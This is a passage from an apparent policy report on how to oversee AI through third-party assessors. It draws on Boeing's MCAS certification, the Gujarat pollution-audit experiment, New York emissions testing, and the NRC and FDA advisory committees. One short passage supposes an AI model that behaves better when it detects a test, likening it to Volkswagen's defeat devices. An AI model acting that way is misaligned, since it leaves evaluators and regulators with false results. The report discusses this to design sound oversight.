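In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a unit member agreed. In 2015 a unit member asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

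In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made that decision did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That year, a unit member raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not take them to the FAA.

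The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. It relied on findings by Boeing's unit for the systems it had delegated. It would have examined MCAS more closely if the system had been classed as safety-critical, but neither Boeing nor the FAA had done so. How closely the FAA examined the software therefore depended on how Boeing had described it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of the certification (DOT OIG, 2020) and then a full audit in February 2021. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA about the changes to MCAS. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that some flight-test staff at the FAA knew of the software's wider scope, but key certification engineers did not. DOT OIG's official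 summary of the audit concludes that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew lost control. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that crew also lost control. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

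The committee's staff acknowledge that unit members did not always break the rules by staying silent. The ODA rules require the company to notify the FAA of a possibly unsafe condition in a product that its unit has approved, but they do not require the individual who notices the condition to do so. An engineer who raised a concern with a manager and received an unsatisfactory answer could therefore take it no further without breaking any rule.

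### Pressure on both sides

Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, at the height of the work on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The survey gave Boeing a clear warning before the MAX entered passenger service, even though the percentages may be too high, if people with grievances were more likely to reply, or too low, if frightened people kept quiet.

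The structure of the unit made this worse. Aviación al Día (2021) reports that the 2021 audit found cases in which an engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. An engineer in that position can be a poor judge of the work even without threats from a manager. A whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee describes similar problems on other programmes, including the Boeing 787, where a senior engineer thought the company had still not dealt with warnings about the supply chain.

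The FAA's own specialists also met resistance. The House committee describes a dispute over lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. A unit member who contacted the FAA therefore could not be sure of its support.

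The FAA also had few people to oversee the unit. Historically, it assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to Boeing, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. The unit had at least 1,000 members in 2024, or more than 10 for each FAA engineer at that historical staffing level. The inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance this oversight with their own certification work. The FAA had no method for directing its checks at the riskiest parts of the unit's work, so it did not use its small staff as well as it could have.

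### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- **Approval:** the FAA must approve each new member of a unit that works on aircraft design. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* applies this to anyone selected from 1 January 2022.
- **Interference:** the law forbids a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA.
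- **Direct contact:** a company may not stop its unit members from speaking to the FAA or asking for its advice.
- **Disclosure:** manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and must keep it up to date.
- **Review:** a panel of experts had to examine the safety culture of companies with these powers and the independence of their units.

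A central ODA Office at the FAA oversees delegation across the industry.

The disclosure duty is probably the most valuable of these changes. It applies to the company even if unit members are afraid to speak up, and it would have covered the redesign of March 2016. The ban on interference adds less, because the 2005 rules already required companies to prevent it. Approving individuals lets the FAA reject unqualified candidates, but the company still proposes and pays them.

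### What the expert panel found

From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, makes 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The law reserved at least five seats for FAA employees, and one went to the manager of the office that oversees Boeing. These members gave the panel inside knowledge, but they were also reviewing their own agency.

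Boeing had moved its unit out of the design departments in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The panel accepted that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart. A unit member's company supervisor also took part in the annual audit of that person's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether the reforms had worked, but Boeing did not supply any.

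Many employees did not trust the company's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not trace how managers handled these reports. Fear of retaliation featured prominently in the Associated Press's account (Koenig, 2024). The panel also calculated that product safety had accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

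Interviewees described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member could therefore resist pressure from colleagues, only to find that the regulator had given way. FAA staff had also asked unit members for information beyond their delegated tasks, such as how Boeing supervised its suppliers. This is understandable in an understaffed agency, but it turns an assessor into an informant and gives colleagues a reason to stop talking to them. An embedded AI evaluator would need a clear written list of what goes to the authorities, so that the developer's staff know what will be reported.

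The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its report, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded the model for nearly a month, as Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* reports.

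The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue final airworthiness certificates years before this accident, though people often assume the accident was the reason. It did so for the MAX after the crashes and for the 787 because of production defects. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Period | Who issued final certificates for the 737 MAX | Who issued them for the 787 |
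|---|---|---|
| From November 2019 | FAA | Boeing's unit could |
| From February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| From 29 September 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

The Alaska Airlines aircraft was a few months old, so the FAA's staff, rather than Boeing's, had issued its certificate. Certifying the finished aircraft did not catch a mistake made earlier in the factory. It would not have stopped MCAS either, because the two aircraft that crashed had the software the FAA had approved. But an airworthiness check could have caught a different fault. Boeing delivered most of the MAX fleet with a warning light that did not work. The light, which was part of the approved design, was meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. One unit member knew about the fault and did not tell the FAA.

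The FAA had tried to return Boeing's powers in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later criticised the attempt because the agency had set no objective criteria, problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and the decision on the 787 was based on three inspections. The door-plug accident ended the plan.

The second attempt was more careful. The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, and after eight months FAA (2026) announced that the quality findings were "comparable" whoever did the work. An AI regulator could sensibly copy this experiment by taking turns with a private assessor. But the announcement gave no figures, and similar results could mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same defects. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and wanted its powers back, so its inspectors had a strong reason to be strict during the trial.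 A better test would have both sides inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's findings, and continue after Boeing regained its powers.

Boeing's wider authorisation never lapsed, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. The agency says it will continue its own inspections and audits of the production line, with more attention to earlier stages of manufacture. The door plug blowout suggests that inspecting production is a better use of its inspectors than signing certificates. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to an existing model, under which Boeing added MCAS to a design from 1967.

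### Whether the FAA could do without delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to aviation's long safety record, which the inspector general called excellent even in the audit that criticised the FAA. The agency has delegated throughout that history, so delegation is compatible with safe flying, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed because pilot training, accident investigation and more reliable engines also made flying safer. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX. Defenders can take this as evidence that nobody cheated, but it also means that the process could approve a dangerous aircraft when everyone followed it.

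The argument from expertise is stronger. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. An FAA engineer who visits occasionally will seldom know a system as well as the people who built it. Unit members hear about problems early, while a change is still cheap.

But most of those 40,000 engineers design aircraft rather than certify them. To replace the unit, the FAA would need about 1,000 people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $200 million a year, which Boeing could pay through a compulsory fee like the one that funds the PCAOB. Recruitment is the harder problem. The expert panel found that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversees it. An agency that hired 1,000 certification engineers would have to take most of them from manufacturers, and after a few years away from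 design work, these engineers would know less about the newest aircraft.

The FAA therefore has good reason to keep delegating, but it needs enough in-house experts to decide what to delegate. In 2016, a handful of engineers might well have found the flaw in MCAS if they had asked what had changed in the system and what would happen if its single sensor failed. For that kind of questioning, the FAA would need dozens more people, not a thousand, and managers who did not overrule them at the manufacturer's request.

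Dario Amodei takes the aviation agency as a model for AI oversight. An AI agency built that way would probably delegate too, since developers employ most of the people who understand the models. It would face the MCAS problem more often, because a developer can, within weeks, extend what a model does and describe the result as a minor update. The EU's Code of Practice already lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model it judges about as safe as an earlier one. The law should require developers to report extensions of what a model does directly to the agency, and should require an embedded evaluator who learns of an unreported one to report it too.

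## Pollution audits in Gujarat and vehicle emissions tests in New York

The inquiries into Boeing described the pressure on its assessors in detail, but they could not show how the same people would have worked without it. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, made this kind of comparison with pollution auditors. For two years, some audit firms there worked under the client-pays model at some factories and under a reformed system at others, while independent engineers repeated a sample of their measurements. A study of vehicle testing stations in New York State provides further evidence on how assessors behave when they compete for customers.

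### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced a yearly outside audit for factories with high pollution potential, because government inspections seemed to have failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme, whose written rules were strict. Each four-person audit team needed relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that filed no audit report.

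The plant, however, chose and paid its auditor. The audit team was supposed to visit and take samples in three different seasons, which would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but it lost.

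The board could have seen from the price alone that something was wrong. An AI overseer could run the same check by asking assessors for their fees and hours worked. Illinois does not require audit reports to include either.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

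- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

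In the inequality F > p × L, random assignment and pooled pay remove most of F, the value of pleasing the client. The repeat visits raise p, and paying auditors well raises L, because they lose more if they are removed from the scheme.

A 20% chance of a repeat visit can also strongly deter an auditor who has many clients. If an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a visit, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that engineers check at least one of them. An AI assessor with one client would face only a 20% chance, so an AI overseer would have to re-check a much larger share of reports to deter falsification as strongly.

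### What the engineers found

Near the end of the second year, engineers also visited plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

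The engineers did not find the same cluster, as they would have if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply. The old system also concealed good performance. The engineers found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper to invent a reading just below the limit than to document a very low one.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

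Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. A competence test would not have separated honest firms from dishonest ones here, because a firm's honesty depended on who had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the reformed audit system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to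 0.11. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the authors' research network, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs would weaken that effect because it does not expressly oblige a developer to fix what an assessor finds.

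### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately and the reformed plants received them all together. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, although something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed. The repeat visits also seem to have had their own effect, because auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if engineers had recently checked another of their clients.

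Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business despite the occasional check. If an authority assigns auditors but pays too little, they cannot afford to take the samples. If it pays well but never checks, they can keep the money and invent the readings. A law that introduced only pooled funding for AI assessors would therefore rely on an approach the experiment did not test.

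The blog gulzar05 (2015) questioned the need for a long, expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the client picks and pays, and called the old scheme a "straw-man". The direction of the result was predictable, but the trial was needed to learn its size. Such schemes are also still being adopted. In 2026, Illinois gave AI developers the right to choose and pay their auditors.

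A more serious limitation is that the experiment lasted only two years. Engineers who kept returning to the same plants might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants under each system also filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants may have been among them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they consider these numbers far from definitive.

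### How much of the reform India kept

Gujarat adopted most of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that in 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors, and put them into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the match. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes.

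India's national auditor, CAG, later criticised how the state used the scheme. Its *Performance Audit Report of “Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat”* (2022), which covers the years up to 2020–21, found that the audit reports did not assess how polluting particular industries were and that the public could not see the environmental information. CAG concluded that the purpose of the scheme "is defeated". Auditors may still have been measuring honestly, but only new repeat measurements could establish that.

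In August 2025 India's national government issued its own rules for environmental auditors. The notification by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another clause refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. It leaves fees to later guidelines. A new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, but its list of duties doesn't specify what share of audits to repeat. The national rules copy random assignment more clearly than the other parts of Gujarat's reform, though the conflicting clause makes even that requirement ambiguous.

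State pollution boards are also short of staff. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant. The government presents private auditors as a remedy for this shortage, but the boards still need people to act on what the auditors report.

### Vehicle tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions. It also sets the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most stations repair cars too, and a loyal customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

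Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured local competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year.

Each additional rival station nearby raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. The effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so each rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect. The study estimates that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby.

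Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, the researchers could not test any cars again, so they had to infer leniency from the pattern of passes. The pattern is convincing:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition affected results for cars built before 2001, whose computerised tests were easier to manipulate, but had little effect for newer ones.
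- Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones.
- Luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations, gained almost nothing from competition.

However, stations choose where to open, and the study acknowledges that its results do not prove that competition caused the leniency. It still supports that view more firmly than the disputed research on credit ratings does, because few other explanations would fit all four patterns.

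New York also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109 that year. So competition was linked to leniency even in a market with licences, inspections and penalties. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar market, in which licensed assessors compete for clients, but would not require regular re-checks.

New York's fixed price may have made matters worse, because stations that could not offer discounts could still attract drivers by passing their cars. In Gujarat, a fixed fee helped auditors to be honest because the plants could not choose different auditors. If Congress capped the fees of AI assessors but let developers choose among them, it would be copying New York's system.

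Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that inspectors who changed jobs adapted to their new employer's pass rates. This is a reason to doubt the British plan to start by certifying individual AI assessors, since a conscientious person may become lenient at a lenient firm.

Inspectors can also become more lenient with sites they know. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if their team had less training, or if the factory rather than the brand paid. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but its finding on payment is consistent with that experiment.

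### Which AI assessments a second team can repeat

The engineers in Gujarat could catch a false report because the amount of soot a chimney emits does not depend on who measures it. Only some AI assessments have a true value that is similarly independent of the assessor.

| Assessment | Can a second team repeat it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed set of test tasks | Yes | Needs the same model version, tools and number of attempts |
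| Showing that a particular attack works | Yes | The developer may have fixed the flaw |
| Checking records, such as the date of an incident report | Yes | Someone may have altered the records |
| Measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work | Partly, with new participants | Slow and expensive, and people differ |
| Searching for unknown flaws | Only by making a new search | Finding nothing proves little |
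| Judging whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable | No, a second team can only give its own opinion | Nobody knows the true value |

Even the repeatable tests give results that vary by chance. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. Two honest teams that each tried such an attack 100 times could get success rates 14 percentage points apart. Punishing every difference would therefore punish honest assessors, so an overseer should look for large gaps, or for small ones that always favour the client.

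A positive finding is much easier to re-check than a negative one. Anyone with access to the same model can try an attack that CAISI has described. But if one team stops early and misses a flaw, a second team that also stops early will confirm the mistake. Re-checking a negative finding therefore requires a team that is at least as persistent as the first and uses different methods.

Repeating a test can also produce the same wrong result if the product being tested can detect the test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars behaved during them. A second laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same false result. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would cause the same problem, so some re-checks should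 use records of the model's ordinary work.

For the judgements in the last row, agreement between two teams doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a mistaken assumption. If they disagree, the overseer still doesn't know which team is right. The overseer can check whether each team read the evidence and whether its conclusion follows from that evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. It can also ask assessors to state which measurable facts their conclusion depends on, and have someone test those facts.

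Planting flaws in a model can create a true value where none exists. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies on its own and engineers could measure it. In AI, planted flaws would measure an assessor's skill and honesty in finding problems, but not its judgement of how much risk society should accept.

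The accuracy bonus and the repeat visits depend on having a true value to check against, so they would work for only some AI assessments. Random assignment and pooled pay would reduce an assessor's reason to please the developer even when nobody could prove its conclusion wrong. They matter most for the judgements that are hardest to check, although the experiment gives no evidence on how well they work without re-checking.

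A lottery would also be harder to run with a handful of AI assessors than with Gujarat's 40 or so audit firms. Conflicts of interest or a lack of expertise might rule out all but one assessor for a given developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, and this would suit frontier AI. Since auditors seem to become more lenient with factories they know, the overseer could assign a firm for three years but require it to change some of its team each year.

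## Expert committees that advise nuclear and drug regulators

American regulators of nuclear power and medicines ask standing groups of outside experts to examine their staff's reasoning. They do this because some conclusions, such as whether a new type of reactor is safe enough to build, are judgements that repeating a test does little to check. The regulator may ignore the advice, and sometimes does. The staff making these judgements are public officials rather than private firms, but an AI overseer would also have difficulty deciding whether to trust an expert judgement that it could not measure.

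### The reactor committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its staff write a safety evaluation of each application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews the application and the evaluation, then advises the five commissioners who run the agency. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* states that the committee is legally required to advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards.

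By law, the committee that advises the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can have up to 15 members, all part-time. The commissioners appoint them for four-year terms, so the agency under review chooses its own reviewers. The committee also needs the commissioners' consent to advertise for a new member, which it obtained in April 2026 (Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*). The law lets the members choose their own chair, but a 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress would have given that choice to the commissioners. One member introduced in an NRC release had spent seven years at the agency. Former employees know where to look for mistakes, but they may be slow to suspect old colleagues.

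Committee members read the applicant's safety documents and can question the applicant and the regulator's staff. Most of this happens in public, which causes problems when applicants mark too much material as confidential. At the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), vice-chairman Dave Petti described a review in which members had to walk up to a screen to read the evidence and then could not discuss it in the open meeting. He called the resulting letter one of the hardest they ever had to write.

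The staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules. Committee members instead start from what any reactor must do, which is to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material. They then look closely at unfamiliar fuels, coolants, materials and valves. This is a sensible way to review someone else's judgement, because a second reader with the same checklist would tend to miss the same things.

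The committee gives its advice in a public letter, which members draft together until they agree. "We are not a gate that you have to go through," its chairman, Greg Halnon, told the commissioners. By long practice, the agency's senior staff reply to these letters in writing. But when the committee proposes a new safety rule, NRC regulations require the commissioners to answer within 90 days and to give reasons if they refuse or postpone.

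### Advice on two reactors

In 1956 the committee had no basis in law. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked it about the Fermi reactor, a new type planned near Detroit. The committee replied in a letter that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a conditional construction permit two months later and refused to make the letter public. In 1957 Congress responded by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications.

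Part of the Fermi reactor's core melted in 1966 because a loose piece of metal had blocked the flow of coolant, so the accident does not prove that the committee's particular worries were right. But the committee had been reasonable to ask for more information, and by hiding the letter, the Atomic Energy Commission had avoided explaining why it went ahead.

The committee had more influence on a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale, which applied for certification at the end of 2016. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which helps control the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In some accidents, water would boil in the core, leave its boron behind, and condense elsewhere as almost pure water. If enough of that water flowed back into the core, the reaction could restart.

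After committee members questioned this, NuScale added holes to a structure above the core so the boron would keep mixing. In July 2020 the committee recommended certification, but warned that operators could still push water low in boron into the core while recovering from an accident. It wanted the companies that would build and run the plants to deal with that problem later. The NRC certified the design in January 2023.

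The committee got the design changed even though it had no power to block it. Its members could follow the physics in the applicant's own documents, and they raised the problem while NuScale could still fix it. A committee that received only a summary of the staff's conclusions would probably have missed the problem. Advice still has limits, since the committee accepted a reactor with an open safety question and had to rely on others to resolve it.

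### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed up licensing. The order also requires the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows, and to focus the committee's reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues.

The committee has since changed how it chooses its work. Every member used to read a document before the committee decided whether to review it. Now one member with the relevant expertise reads it and makes a recommendation, which the others discuss. Members also begin their review when the NRC accepts an application, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their evaluation. They completed their review of a small reactor planned at Clinch River, Tennessee, in no more than two meetings.

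Starting early is an improvement because it leaves time to fix the problems the committee finds. The novelty test is riskier. When a design is similar to one the NRC has already approved, members will mostly look at what has changed, so they depend on an accurate description of the changes. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a committee looking only for novelty might well have let it through.

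The committee also now works more closely with the staff whose work it reviews. Before the public meetings, its members meet the staff informally and in private to compare lists of what is new in a design. Halnon calls the work a "one team effort" and says members still reach their own conclusions. That may be true, but outsiders can no longer see every disagreement between the committee and the staff.

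On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that makes the narrower role permanent. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. It would:

- set a minimum of seven members, compared with the nine who have served over the past year and 12 about five years earlier;
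- end the automatic referral of applications to extend a reactor's licence, which a regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires;
- end the committee's review of the NRC's safety research every three years;
- abolish its right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days.

The commissioners could still ask for a review of any of these subjects. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) includes statements supporting the rule from Halnon and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh. Halnon's support is some evidence in the rule's favor, since he knows which reviews wasted time, but the commissioners decide whether he gets another term.

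Congress may go further. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act. Under the bill, the committee would review a licence application only when the NRC decided that it should, according to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Diana Harshbarger's office. Members could normally serve only two terms under the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, 2026).

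The bill threatens the committee's independence more than the November rule does, because it would let officials who expected an unwelcome letter avoid asking for one. The rule still requires the NRC to send the committee every application for a new reactor. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

### How drug committees vote

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its staff assess a company's trials, and the agency may then ask one of its advisory committees for an opinion. The members are mostly doctors and scientists in the relevant specialty, and most committees include a consumer representative. An industry representative takes part but cannot vote.

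Members of FDA advisory committees receive briefing documents from the company and the FDA, hear both sides in a public meeting that usually lasts a day, and vote on the FDA's questions. They vote simultaneously, so that the first votes do not sway the rest, and then explain their choices. The FDA does not have to follow the vote or even consult a committee, but if it approves a drug with an entirely new active ingredient without consulting one, a 2007 law requires it to explain why.

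Members must declare their financial interests. The FDA can waive an interest that would normally exclude someone if its need for that person's expertise outweighs the risk of bias. It must publish the waiver before the meeting, which gives critics time to object.

### How often the FDA disagrees

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, compared committees' recommendations with what the FDA then did. The agency departed from the advice in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those and more lenient in the rest. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided, and when the question concerned a product's safety rather than a new approval.

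*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval et al., 2023) seems at first to contradict this. The FDA approved the drug 97% of the time when a committee voted for a first approval, and a third of the time when a committee voted against. On this measure, the FDA was usually more lenient than the committee when they disagreed.

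The difference probably comes from what each study counted. Daval and colleagues followed drugs until late 2022, so a drug that the FDA rejected on a committee's advice and approved three years later after a better trial would count as a departure from that advice, though most people would say the advice had worked. Zhang and colleagues also covered safety decisions, where the agency can be stricter than its advisers in many ways short of a ban.

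Neither study directly measures the committees' influence. The FDA might have made most of the same decisions without a committee, and members who have read its briefing may just be agreeing with its staff. The agency also chooses which products go to a committee and tends to send the difficult ones, so the 22% disagreement rate is weak evidence about easier cases.

The FDA's committees now meet much less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from convening committees on individual drugs. A high rate of agreement between the agency and its advisers would be compatible with the agency avoiding difficult meetings, because advisers can't disagree about drugs they aren't asked to review.

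### Aducanumab

Aducanumab was an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Biogen then analysed further data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined somewhat more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

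In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA had presented its case in a joint briefing document with Biogen, though the document included a critical review by one of the agency's statisticians.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different basis, through accelerated approval, which requires only an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was the removal of amyloid. The FDA had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid met that standard, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

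There was a scientific case for the FDA's decision. Lecanemab, a later drug of the same type, removed amyloid and modestly slowed patients' decline, and the committee supported it unanimously in 2023. But that evidence didn't exist in 2021. If the FDA thought the argument about amyloid was strong, it should have called the committee back to consider it.

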